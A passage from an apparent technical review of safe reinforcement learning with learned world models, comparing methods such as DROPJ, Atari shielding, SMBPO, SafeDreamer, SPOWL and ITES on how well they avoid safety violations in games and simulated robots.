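ReQueST is also slow, because the computer optimises each imagined trajectory while the person waits. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues measured a wait of more than three minutes for each 50-step clip in the racing game. The best ReQueST model needed 75 clips, so the person waited about four hours in addition to spending 102 minutes labelling.

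In their successor, DROPJ, the person creates the clips by playing the game inside the world model. The data for that model came from 600 plays of the real game, with mostly safe driving and some deliberate mistakes to stand in for past failures. A person then used the arrow keys to drive through the world model's predicted images for ten episodes of about 30 seconds each, and could leave the imagined road on purpose. The computer cut the episodes into clips and showed them in pairs.

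For each pair, the person says whether each clip is safe. If only one is safe, it wins automatically. If both are safe, the person says which one shows better driving. The researchers call the reason for a choice its justification, and they turn each answer into a label $\mu$. It is 1 if the first clip wins because the second is unsafe, 0.75 if the first wins for any other reason, and 0.5 for a tie. If the second clip wins, the label is 0 or 0.25. The reward model gives the two clips total rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, and the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

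$$p = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Training moves $p$ towards $\mu$. For a label of 0.75, the best fit is a difference in reward of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. For a label of 1, no difference is large enough, so training keeps pushing the reward of the unsafe clip down. The planner then tends to give up some speed to stay off the grass. Kazantzidis and colleagues state a theorem that such reward models put safety first. Their proof shows that safety labels exert a stronger pull on predictions that are still uncertain, so the car will tend to drive safely but is not guaranteed to.

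The comparison used feedback from real people and covered ten test runs of the best model from each method. Replacing ReQueST's clips with clips of a person's own play, while keeping the same kind of label, made no difference to driving on the grass and increased reward somewhat, though the evidence for the increase was weak ($p$ = 0.06). DROPJ's car, which learned from people's reasons as well as their preferences, spent significantly less time on the grass than cars that had learned from preferences alone. It slowed down for bends, while the others often didn't and sometimes spun out. But it also earned significantly less reward than the best of those cars.

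DROPJ needed 500 comparisons, which took the person about 66 minutes on top of the five minutes of play. When the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car still drove on the grass almost as rarely as usual. But the method broke down when they corrupted more than 15% of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, which are the cases it is meant to handle.

Kazantzidis and colleagues count no unsafe states during DROPJ's training, but they exclude the deliberate mistakes in the 600 recorded games. They suggest that in the real world such recordings could come from controlled failures, such as a vehicle rolling gently into foam barriers or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. Near a cliff, the designer would treat states close to the edge as unsafe, so nobody has to record a fall.

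### Filtering actions in Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli use imagination as a filter, which they call a shield. They took their safety rules from Giacobbe and colleagues, who had found that even the best model-free Atari agents of the time consistently broke these rules. In Assault, a space shooter, the player must not be hit by a laser or let the weapon overheat. In Seaquest, the submarine must not be hit or run out of oxygen, and it may surface only under certain conditions. At each step, the agent receives a label showing whether it has broken a rule.

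The agent uses experience imagined by DreamerV2 to learn a task policy, which is trained to collect reward, and a safe policy, which is trained only to avoid violations. Before each action in the real game, a shield generates 512 imagined futures, each 15 steps long, in which the task policy stays in control. If at least 99% of them look safe, the task policy acts. Otherwise, the safe policy acts.

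Fifteen steps is about one second of play, which may be too short to reveal an irrecoverable state. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate this with a robot on a grid that looks only two squares ahead. It steps onto a conveyor belt because it can't see that the belt ends in acid. Looking further ahead with the world model would be slower and less accurate. They therefore add a safety critic's estimate of the violations still to come at the end of each rollout:

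$$\text{cost} = \sum_{t=1}^{14} \gamma^{t-1}\hat c_t + \min\{v_1(\hat s_{15}),\, v_2(\hat s_{15})\}$$

The predicted cost $\hat c_t$ is near zero in a safe state and near a fixed amount $C$ in a violation. Two critics, $v_1$ and $v_2$, estimate the cost after the rollout ends. The shield uses the lower estimate because critics tend to overestimate cost, which would make the agent too cautious. It treats a future as unsafe if the total cost is at least $\gamma^{29}C$, the discounted cost of one violation 30 steps ahead. The critics therefore extend the shield's lookahead from about one second to about two. Since $\gamma$ is 0.999, the threshold is about 97% of $C$. If the 15 imagined steps contain no violation, the future counts as unsafe only when the critics predict a violation with near certainty.

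| Game | Violations in training, no shield | With shield | Best score, no shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 11,726 | 8,579 | 34,753 | 57,504 |
| Seaquest | 15,697 | 4,889 | 11,400 | 7,040 |

Violations fell by 27% in Assault and by 69% in Seaquest. In Assault, the shielded agent also learned faster and reached a higher best score, perhaps because a player whose weapon doesn't overheat survives longer. In Seaquest, its best score was 38% lower, although Goodall and Belardinelli describe its reward over the course of training as comparable. They call the results preliminary. Each figure comes from a single training run of 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual length, so differences between runs could account for part of the gap, especially in Assault.

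Goodall and Belardinelli prove that with enough imagined futures, the shield's estimate of the risk will be close to the true value, but the proof assumes a perfect world model. Their shield learns its world model, critics and safe policy during the same training run it is supposed to protect. Early in that run, it has few examples of violations from which to predict others, so some of the thousands of violations that still occur with the shield are probably the ones it learned from.

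## When does looking ahead guarantee safety?

Goodall and Belardinelli's shield covers about two seconds of play. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly an irrecoverable state leads to a violation. Thomas and colleagues assume that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps, $H^*$, whatever the agent does. From this, they work out how heavily an agent must penalise violations so that it never prefers an action that makes one unavoidable.

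A braking car fits the assumption. Suppose the car from the earlier example has a top speed of 20 metres per second, from which it needs 2.5 seconds to stop. Once it can no longer avoid a pedestrian, braking as hard as possible delays the collision the longest, but the collision still happens within 2.5 seconds. If the agent acts ten times a second, $H^*$ is 25.

The assumption that unavoidable failure happens within a fixed time does not hold for a ball near the top of a smooth hill. If nothing can push the ball back, it will eventually roll off, but the time this takes grows without limit the closer it starts to the top. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, rely on a similar assumption and show that it conflicts with the smooth continuous-time dynamics that engineers often use. They argue that such models often predict much longer delays before failure than engineers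 observe in practice.

### How large must the penalty be?

Thomas and colleagues change the task so that an agent that commits a violation stays in that state for ever and receives a reward of $-C$ at every step. They then compare two returns. After an unsafe action, the agent can earn at most $r_{\max}$ per step for $H^*$ steps, followed by $-C$ per step. After a safe action, it can avoid violations for ever and earn at least $r_{\min}$ per step. Multiplying both returns by $1-\gamma$ removes the fractions, and the safe action is always worth more if

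$$r_{\max} - \gamma^{H^*}\,(r_{\max} + C) < r_{\min}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

The table shows this calculation for rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99. The last column converts the per-step penalty $C$ into a single penalty at the moment of the violation.

| $H^*$ | Most the agent can earn before the violation | $C$ must exceed | Equivalent single penalty |
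|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 151 | about 15,100 |

A distant harm needs a much larger penalty because the agent has more time to collect reward before the harm occurs and because discounting shrinks the penalty. If the harm is 500 steps away, the agent can first earn almost all of the 100 in discounted reward that it could ever earn, and the penalty keeps less than 1% of its weight.

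The number of steps also depends on how often the agent acts. At ten actions a second, the car needs a $C$ of about 0.29. At 100 actions a second, $H^*$ rises to 250 and the same car needs a $C$ of about 11, unless the designer also changes the discount factor.

Massiani and colleagues prove a similar result and use it to advise penalising the earliest stage of a failure, because a shorter delay needs a smaller penalty. For example, a robot that drives off a shelf should receive the penalty when it leaves the edge, not when it hits the floor. This requires the designer to recognise some irrecoverable states in advance.

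Another simulation involved a satellite that had to avoid both crashing and drifting out of radio range. The satellite earned a reward of 1 for being near the right height, even if it was moving too fast to avoid failure. With a discount factor of 0.6, the penalty had to reach 111 to make every safe state worth more than the irrecoverable ones.

In theory, a designer could choose a very large penalty, but in practice this can discourage exploration and make the values harder to learn. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network approximates the values.

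A penalty also works poorly when the designer accepts some risk. In one example, the agent should take a risky action 10% of the time. It always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never does if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10 it is indifferent, so no penalty reliably produces the intended behaviour.

Randomness can raise the required penalty further. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, consider tasks without discounting that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. They prove that the best policy minimises the probability of an unsafe ending if the reward for one is lower than both $R_{\min}$ and

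$$-(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{\kappa}$$

$D$ is the longest average time to finish among policies that eventually finish. $\kappa$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. It is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as the ending depends more on chance. If rewards range from −1 to 0 and $D$ is 100, the penalty must exceed 100 when $\kappa$ is 1 and 1,000 when $\kappa$ is 0.1.

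None of these bounds requires a world model. Nangue Tasse and colleagues use a model-free agent that estimates the penalty from its own value estimates. In random environments, the agent increases the penalty as it accidentally enters unsafe states. A large enough penalty gives an agent the right preferences, but the agent still has to learn which actions lead to violations.

### Allowing for errors in the model

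A world model can supply that knowledge before the first violation, but it will sometimes be wrong. Thomas and colleagues therefore consider a model that predicts a set of possible next states, $\hat T(s,a)$, instead of a single one. They call the model calibrated if this set always contains the state that really follows. The agent then values each action by the worst state in the set:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \tilde r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s' \in \hat T(s,a)} \max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a')$$

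Here $\tilde r$ is the reward with the penalty included. The minimum selects the worst possible next state, and the maximum selects the agent's best action from there. Thomas and colleagues call this update the Bellmin operator, a variation on the Bellman operator that underlies Q-learning. They prove that repeating it always converges to the same values. If the model is calibrated, these pessimistic values are never higher than the true ones.

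Their main theorem is that if at least one action in a state has a pessimistic value of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ or more, the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe. The penalty ensures that every unsafe action has a true value below this threshold, and an action's pessimistic value can't exceed its true value. Any action whose pessimistic value reaches the threshold must therefore be safe.

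For rewards between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0. Suppose a car is moving at 20 metres per second, 40 metres from a pedestrian, and its model predicts that the brakes will slow it by 7 to 9 metres per second every second. Even in the worst case it stops within 29 metres, so braking has a pessimistic value of at least 0 and the theorem applies. On an unfamiliar surface, the model might predict anything from 4 to 9. In the worst case the car then needs 50 metres to stop, and a large enough penalty pushes the pessimistic value of braking below 0. The theorem no longer guarantees anything, even if the brakes would work well.

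Calibration alone is not enough to guarantee safety. A model that always predicted "any state is possible" would be calibrated, but the agent could never use it to show that an action is safe. Thomas and colleagues expect the predicted sets to be large far from the states in the agent's data, and think the theorem's condition plausibly holds for states the agent has already visited.

The theorem also covers only one state at a time. An agent might take an action that earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state whose best pessimistic value is −0.5. The action's pessimistic value is 1 − 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.5, so the theorem guarantees the action is safe. But in the new state, no action reaches the threshold. A safe action still exists there, but the agent can't be sure which one it is.

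### The algorithm and its test

To put these ideas into practice, Thomas and colleagues added the penalty to an existing model-based learner, MBPO. The result, SMBPO, works as follows:

1. The agent acts at random to collect its first data.
2. It follows its current policy for one episode and adds the steps to its data.
3. It retrains several neural-network world models on all the data. They start from different random weights, so their predictions differ.
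4. It calculates $C$ from the penalty bound, using the highest and lowest rewards it has received so far.
5. Starting from real states in its data, it imagines rollouts of $H$ steps under its current policy, picking one of the models at random for each step.
6. It improves its value estimates and policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% imagined steps. Any violation, real or imagined, has a value of $-C/(1-\gamma)$.
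7. It returns to step 2.

As with DreamerV2, the agent imagines futures only during training. Thomas and colleagues note that planning before each action might be too slow for a robot, and that a planner with a short horizon may neglect later rewards. A single training run took up to 72 hours on one graphics processor.

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a cheetah-like runner, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The robots earned reward for moving forward, minus a small penalty for forceful actions. An episode ended if the hopper, ant or humanoid fell over, or if the cheetah's head touched the ground, and these events counted as safety violations. The standard versions of the hopper, ant and humanoid tasks also give a bonus for every step without a fall, which the team removed so that the reward wouldn't already encourage safety. They used ten-step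 rollouts, which had worked slightly better than five-step ones, and ran each method with five random seeds.

"Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future" compared SMBPO with four model-free safety methods, including Recovery RL and SQRL, and with MBPO, with and without the bonus. SMBPO earned similar or higher returns than the model-free methods, with a fraction of their violations. Part of the difference in violations may reflect faster learning, because an agent that needs less real experience has fewer opportunities to fall.

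Comparing SMBPO with MBPO separates the effect of the penalty from that of the model. MBPO also learned efficiently from imagined rollouts, but it had more violations. Without a penalty, an agent that falls loses only the reward it would have earned afterwards, as with a crash on the fast road. When Thomas and colleagues set $C$ by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower gains in reward.

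### What separates the proof from the experiment?

SMBPO reduced violations but did not eliminate them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the algorithm departs from its assumptions in several ways.

Nobody knows $H^*$ for these robots, so Thomas and colleagues treat the rollout length as a setting to tune. If ten steps is too short, the rollouts can end before a fall that is already unavoidable, and a penalty calculated for ten steps may be too small. Longer rollouts would cover more of these cases, but prediction errors build up with each step.

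The models are also unlikely to be calibrated in the strict sense. Several networks can predict several next states, but a robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so the true next state will almost never exactly match any prediction.

Even with these sets, SMBPO learns from the average over the models rather than the worst prediction, because Thomas and colleagues found that using the worst case made the agent too cautious and hindered exploration. The theorem's guarantee depends on the worst case, so it doesn't apply to the average.

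The first data come from random actions, which can make a robot fall before it has a model. As Roderick and colleagues pointed out, no method can guarantee safety at this stage without prior knowledge. The designer must also specify every violation, so the agent could still break a vase if the designer didn't list that as a violation.

Finally, the proof covers only deterministic environments. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random ones but don't test it experimentally. In the extension, an action counts as irrecoverable if the risk of a violation is at least $p$ even under the best policy, and such an action leads to a violation within $H$ steps with a probability of at least $q$. As it stands, the extension has a flaw. In their derivation, a large penalty can separate irrecoverable actions from the others only if $q\gamma^H$ is greater than $p$, which is impossible because,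 as they also note, $q$ can't be greater than $p$.

### Starting from a safe policy

Later work replaces the random start with a policy that is already known to be cautious. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, call their method SOOPER. It needs a backup policy, which can come from a simulator or from recorded data and may perform poorly as long as it is safe. A new policy explores, and the backup takes over when the exploring policy might use up a fixed cost budget $d$. At step $t$, the exploring policy may act only if

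$$\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t\, \hat Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

The sum is the cost so far. $\hat Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the agent takes the proposed action and follows the backup from then on. Finding the worst plausible model would take too much computation, so SOOPER uses the average prediction and adds extra cost wherever the model is uncertain. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the first.

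The exploring policy trains on imagined rollouts that end as soon as the backup would take over. At that point, the policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward the backup would earn from there. Training therefore favours behaviour that earns more than the backup without triggering it.

Wendl and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, it stayed within its cost limit throughout learning and ended with roughly twice the reward of its backup policy.

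SOOPER guarantees that an agent's expected cost stays within a limit, but as with the two roads, the agent can meet that limit and still crash occasionally. In this respect, the guarantee is weaker than the one Thomas and colleagues aim for. The proof also requires the backup to be safe under every model that is plausible at the start.

### Checking every plausible model

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to planning for the worst case. The method samples many possible versions of the dynamics and accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays within a limit in every one. If at least one version is close to the real dynamics, and the limit includes a margin for the remaining error, the policy also meets the limit in the real environment.

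In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the method met its cost limit at every stage of learning in all five runs. When Vignola and colleagues applied the limit only to the average model, the agent exceeded it in both tasks. In a similar comparison on a real race car, with three runs, costs were also higher when the agent relied on an average. These results suggest that SMBPO loses some protection by averaging.

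The proof requires a very large number of samples. To include a version close enough to the truth with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the method needs

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\left(1 - e^{-d_x\left(B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta)\right)}\right)}$$

samples. Here $d_x$ is the number of variables in the state, and $B$ limits how far the true dynamics can depart from the designer's initial model. The term $\phi(\zeta)$ is never negative and grows as the required closeness $\zeta$ becomes stricter. Even if $\phi(\zeta)$ were zero, a $B$ of 2 and a $\delta$ of 0.05 would require about 8,900 samples for four variables. For 45 variables, the size of the race car's input, they would require more than $10^{39}$.

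Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. For the race car, they used an ensemble of neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses an ensemble, but to decide when to rely on a learned model's predictions while training a safety filter. The predictions are used only where the networks' disagreement is below a threshold.

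### Always keeping a way back

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) guarantees safety in every state the agent visits, not just on average. The guarantee allows for bounded random disturbances and doesn't require anyone to reset the agent between attempts.

The agent starts in a known safe set, which is a set of states where it has a policy that keeps it safe indefinitely. For a car, this might mean driving in an empty area, slowly enough to stop at any time. Every plan must avoid violations and end in the safe set under all the dynamics that fit the data so far. The agent doesn't need to know $H^*$, because it never enters a state without a safe way back.

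This also keeps the agent from reaching a state where it has no action it can be sure is safe. If it finds no better plan at the next step, it can follow the rest of the old one. It doesn't have to return to the safe set each time, but it must always be able to.

To learn more about the dynamics, the agent looks for plans that would reach uncertain states under at least one plausible version of the dynamics. If it reaches such a state, it collects data there. If it ends up somewhere else, the difference shows where its model was wrong. Both outcomes are safe because the plan had to be safe under every plausible version. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never violates a safety constraint and, after a finite amount of exploration, comes close to the best performance it can safely reach. They demonstrate the method on car racing and drone navigation.

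To get this guarantee, the agent has to plan while it acts, and the designer has to provide much more than a list of violations. The proof requires an initial safe set, a limit on the size of the disturbances and a known bound on how complicated the true dynamics can be. The agent also explores only by gradually extending behaviour it already knows to be safe, so it may never find a faster safe route if every gradual change from its present behaviour to that route passes through unsafe behaviour.

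## How much safer are agents with learned world models in tests?

Designers of a robot that sees through a camera rarely have the prior knowledge that Prajapat and colleagues' guarantee requires. Agents that rely on camera images usually learn their world models with large neural networks and have no proof of safety, so researchers have to test how safe they are.

Many comparisons since 2023 use Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks. A robot has to reach a series of goals, push a box to a target or press the right buttons, while hazard zones, vases, pillars or moving obstacles get in its way. The robots range from Point, which can only turn and drive, to the four-legged Doggo and Ant. The robot's cost typically rises by 1 for each step it spends in a hazard zone or touching an obstacle. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, use three scores that are common for these tasks:

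- The return is the total reward in a test episode.
- The episode cost is the total cost in a test episode.
- The cost rate is the total cost during training divided by the number of training steps.

The usual limit on the average episode cost is 25, which allows violations on 2.5% of the steps in a 1,000-step episode. Huang and colleagues used a limit of 2. The cost measures time in violation, not the number of accidents, so a robot that sits in one hazard zone for 30 steps scores the same as one that hits 30 obstacles for one step each. The robot also starts in a safe place and can avoid all cost by standing still, so a low cost means little unless the return is also high.

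Violations during training should be counted separately, because an agent that ends up safe can have committed many while learning. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) trained an agent to walk the Doggo robot to its goals. After five million steps, its average safety cost was 0.3 per episode. But its cost rate over all of training was 0.0286 per step, or nearly 29 per 1,000 steps and about 143,000 in total. The final cost matters most if the agent learns in a simulator before moving to a real robot, but an agent that learns on the real robot does the damage from training before it becomes safe.

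### Planning under a cost limit

SafeDreamer adds costs to DreamerV3, a successor of the world-model learner that Goodall and Belardinelli used for their shield. Its world model compresses each observation into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how this state will change. From each predicted state, the model also predicts a reward and a cost. One version of SafeDreamer plans before every action:

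1. It samples 500 sequences of 15 actions from a probability distribution.
2. It runs each sequence through the world model and adds up the predicted costs.
3. It scales this sum up to the length of an episode, and counts the sequence as safe if the result is below the limit.
4. If enough sequences are safe, it keeps the safe ones with the highest predicted return. Otherwise, it keeps the sequences with the lowest predicted cost, even if they exceed the limit.
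5. It fits the distribution to the sequences it kept and samples again. After six rounds, it carries out the first action of a sequence and starts over.

The test in step 3 is

$$\frac{L}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\hat c_t < b$$

where $L$ is the length of an episode, $H$ is 15, $\hat c_t$ is the predicted cost and $b$ is the limit. With an $L$ of 1,000, a single violation within the 15 steps scales up to about 67, far above a limit of 2. The planner therefore rejects any plan that clearly leads to a violation, as long as it has enough others to choose from. Huang and colleagues did not set the limit to 0 for tasks with images, because small errors in the predicted costs could then make every plan fail.

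Another version, like SMBPO, plans only during training. It improves a policy on 15-step imagined rollouts, with a penalty on predicted safety cost that grows while the agent exceeds its cost limit. On five tasks with camera images, with five runs per experiment, it got about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier constrained agent, with a 94.3% lower safety cost. LAMBDA also has a world model, so this improvement doesn't show an advantage over model-free learning.

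In tests, a world model by itself has done little for safety. In a car-racing game where every step with a skidding wheel costs 1, DreamerV3 without a cost limit had a return of 775 and a cost of 580 per episode, while SafeDreamer had a return of 763 and a cost of 0.04. On a simulated Formula One track, SafeDreamer reduced the cost from 56 to 0.4, but the return also fell, from 32 to 25. In *RECREG* (2026), DreamerV3 had the highest return on PointGoal1, in which the Point robot has to reach goals, but its violation rate was 5.6% over five seeds. Adding a cost penalty to the same kind of agent reduced this to 1.1%, and two shielding methods reduced it to 0.5% or less. The penalised agent's return was 14% lower than DreamerV3's, and the shielded agents' returns were 22% and 25% lower.

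Huang and colleagues also compared SafeDreamer with model-free constrained learners on PointGoal1 and its car equivalent, CarGoal1, using lists of measurements instead of images as input. The model-free learners reduced their costs but earned less reward. Huang and colleagues gave them larger networks to make the comparison fairer, but set their cost limit to 2 instead of the usual 25. SafeDreamer had another advantage because it calculated costs from the measurements its world model predicted, which seems to require knowing the rule that assigns the costs.

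One baseline planned 15 steps ahead with the simulator itself, so it had no model errors, but it still struggled to stay safe in PointButton1, where obstacles move around. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the short horizon and the lack of a critic to estimate later costs. In their ablations, which change one part of an agent at a time, SafeDreamer's ability to reduce cost depended heavily on the size of its latent state and on whether it learned to reconstruct its observations.

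### Switching between a plan and a policy

Latyshev and colleagues designed their agent, SPOWL, to cope with a world model that is sometimes wrong. It learns a cautious policy and also plans three steps ahead. With a fixed limit on violations per plan, SPOWL either explored too little to learn or had many more violations. Allowing even one violation per three-step plan could lead to about 70 in 200 steps.

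Instead of using a fixed limit, SPOWL compares its plans with its policy. It looks for plans that have at least the average predicted return of the policy's own rollouts, and at most their average predicted cost. It then takes the planned action $a_{\text{plan}}$ instead of the policy's action $a_\pi$ only if

$$\hat Q(z,a_{\text{plan}}) \ge \hat Q(z,a_\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad \hat Q_c(z,a_{\text{plan}}) \le \hat Q_c(z,a_\pi)$$

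where $z$ is the latent state, $\hat Q$ estimates the return and $\hat Q_c$ estimates the cost. A plan that promises more reward at a higher cost therefore loses to the policy.

The table gives the return and then the episode cost after five million training steps. SPOWL builds on TD-MPC2, which has a world model but no cost limit. PPO-Lag and CVPO are model-free.

| Task | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lag, limit 2 | CVPO, limit 25 |
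|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 8.5 / 13.5 | 15.3 / 22.9 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 1.8 / 35.9 | 2.0 / 22.6 |
| PointPush1 | 18.7 / 1.8 | 20.8 / 34.2 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 1.5 / 33.5 | 10.4 / 25.8 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 43.7 | 10.1 / 53.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 | 3.5 / 7.5 | 20.2 / 34.8 |
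| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 1.1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| AntGoal1 | 38.9 / 2.0 | 61.0 / 70.9 | 0.2 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 | 4.3 / 41.5 |

TD-MPC2 has both the highest return and the highest cost in every task. SPOWL's return is between 2% and 70% lower, but its cost is also lower, at between 0.3 and 5.4. SPOWL has a far higher return than PPO-Lag, the model-free learner in the table with a similarly strict cost limit. CVPO matches SPOWL's return in PointButton1, but its cost is ten times as high.

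SafeDreamer does much worse here than in Huang and colleagues' own tests, where it kept costs close to zero without losing much reward. Some of the gap may exist because Latyshev and colleagues gave every agent measurements instead of images. The Ant result doesn't measure SafeDreamer's planning, because the program needs episodes longer than 16 steps. Ant's episodes can end earlier, so SafeDreamer could not start collecting data.

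SPOWL's lead is also smaller during training. SafeDreamer had a lower cost rate in five of the seven tasks. With Doggo, two model-free learners also had lower cost rates than SPOWL, though neither learned to reach the goals. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that SPOWL may violate safety constraints early in training, which they consider the main problem to solve before it can learn in the real world.

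One experiment ran SPOWL with only its planner and with only its policy to find out what planning contributes. Planning increased the return in PointGoal1, where the dynamics are simple, and reduced violations in PointPush1, where a badly placed box can cause trouble later. With Doggo, the policy improved faster, and the planner caught up only near the end. In the full agent, more than 60% of actions came from planning. These tests do not show how SPOWL would do without a world model, because the policy also learns from latent states that the model predicts.

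Latyshev and colleagues found that training the model to reconstruct its observations made SPOWL no safer and reduced its return. Their model and Huang and colleagues' model learn different things, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A model may predict many details that are irrelevant to safety, or omit most details and still represent the hazards. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that predicts reward can represent two situations as the same even when they differ in something the agent needs to know to stay safe. They conclude that accurate prediction alone doesn't establish that an agent is safe.

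### Dividing a long task into short ones

A 15-step plan is of limited use in a maze, where the agent may have to move away from its goal to get around a wall. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) addresses this with ITES, a method that uses two policies. A high-level policy chooses a subgoal about ten steps away, and a low-level policy moves the robot there. The high-level policy learns to choose subgoals that a cost model estimates are likely to be safe.

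A safe subgoal doesn't ensure a safe route to it, since the robot may swing too wide or move too fast on the way. During training, the world model therefore predicts the low-level policy's next few steps. The number of steps is random, and the cost model scores only the last predicted state. Over many updates, this covers the whole route. Gorbov and colleagues also tried adding up the costs of all the predicted states, but training was then less stable and the agent less safe.

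The tests of ITES used two mazes with the Ant robot and a task in which a robot arm pushes an object, with five seeds each. In the simpler maze, ITES reached the goal 88% of the time with an average cost of 15.2, against a limit of 25. In the harder maze, it succeeded 35% of the time with a cost of 183, against a limit of 200. With the arm, it succeeded 42% of the time with a cost of 12.8, against a limit of 25. SafeDreamer never succeeded in any of the three tasks, and its cost in the simpler maze was low because it hardly moved.

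Gorbov and colleagues write that ITES met its limit consistently across seeds. But in the simpler maze, they report an average cost of 15.2 with a spread of 17.3. If that spread is the standard deviation over the five runs, at least one run must have exceeded the limit of 25, because five costs between 0 and 25 with that average cannot vary so much.

Gorbov and colleagues also built a hierarchical agent that chooses subgoals, as ITES does, but has only a cost penalty and no world model. In the simpler maze, it succeeded about as often as ITES, which suggests that subgoals, rather than a better world model, explain why ITES succeeded in the mazes where SafeDreamer failed. ITES's cost was 42% lower than this agent's, a better measure of what the world model and cost model together contribute than the comparison with SafeDreamer.

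The ablations suggest that the world model accounts for the smaller part of the reduction in cost. Choosing safe subgoals reduced the cost substantially, and checking the imagined route reduced it further and made it vary less. With the imagined check but no high-level policy, the agent had much higher costs in PointGoal1. The check covered only ten steps, and the world model's predictions became inaccurate over longer rollouts.

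### Where model-free agents do as well

Some results in the same work favour model-free learning. Gorbov and colleagues also tested short tasks with a looser cost limit of 40. FOCOPS and PPO-Lag are model-free. The table again lists return, then cost.

| Task | ITES | SafeDreamer | FOCOPS | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 19.6 / 32.8 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 15.0 / 33.7 | 13.0 / 25.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 18.3 / 21.7 | 6.6 / 0 | 15.2 / 31.7 | 13.3 / 21.7 |
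| PointGoal1, reward only at goals | 8.6 / 33.5 | 0.5 / 3.2 | 7.6 / 22.9 | 6.9 / 32.6 |

Both model-free learners earned higher returns than SafeDreamer in all three tasks, and their average costs were within the limit. In the third task, FOCOPS came within 12% of ITES's return at about two-thirds of ITES's cost. Gorbov and colleagues base their claim that simple model-free algorithms can't learn this task on two other learners that did badly.

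Results vary widely around these averages. FOCOPS's cost in CarGoal1 averages 31.7 with a spread of 93.5, so it must sometimes have gone far over the limit. The comparison also puts SafeDreamer at a disadvantage, because it aims for almost no violations but gets no credit for keeping its cost well below 40. SafeDreamer's figures for PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 are identical to those in the SPOWL comparison, which is by the same three researchers, so they don't independently confirm its poor performance.

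*PIGDreamer* (2025) compares a world-model agent with a cost limit of 2 to published results for four model-free learners with a limit of 25. In CarGoal1, three of the four model-free learners had returns of 21.5 to 23.2 and costs between 26 and 28, while PIGDreamer had a return of 14.5 and a cost of 4.2. In PointButton1, the model-free learner FOCOPS had a return of 8.9 and a cost of 10.2, close to PIGDreamer's 9.6 and 12.5. PIGDreamer exceeded its own limit in both tasks, even though it had extra information about the environment's state during training.

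The choice of cost limit explains much of this pattern. When Latyshev and colleagues tightened PPO-Lag's limit from 25 to 2 in CarGoal1, its cost fell from 30.5 to 7.5, but its return also fell, from 18.4 to 3.5. Model-free learners are competitive when a designer can accept a few dozen violations per episode, but the better world-model agents are clearly ahead in these simulations when the limit is close to zero.

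### Robot arms trained in imagined video

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the approach to vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It trains the policy inside a video world model with 14 billion parameters, which simulates 16 attempts at a task, such as putting a bowl on a plate, from the same starting image. One network uses the predicted images to classify each attempt as a success or failure, and another estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. Training favours attempts that do better than the others in the group and penalises likely collisions, with a larger penalty when the average predicted collision risk exceeds a limit.

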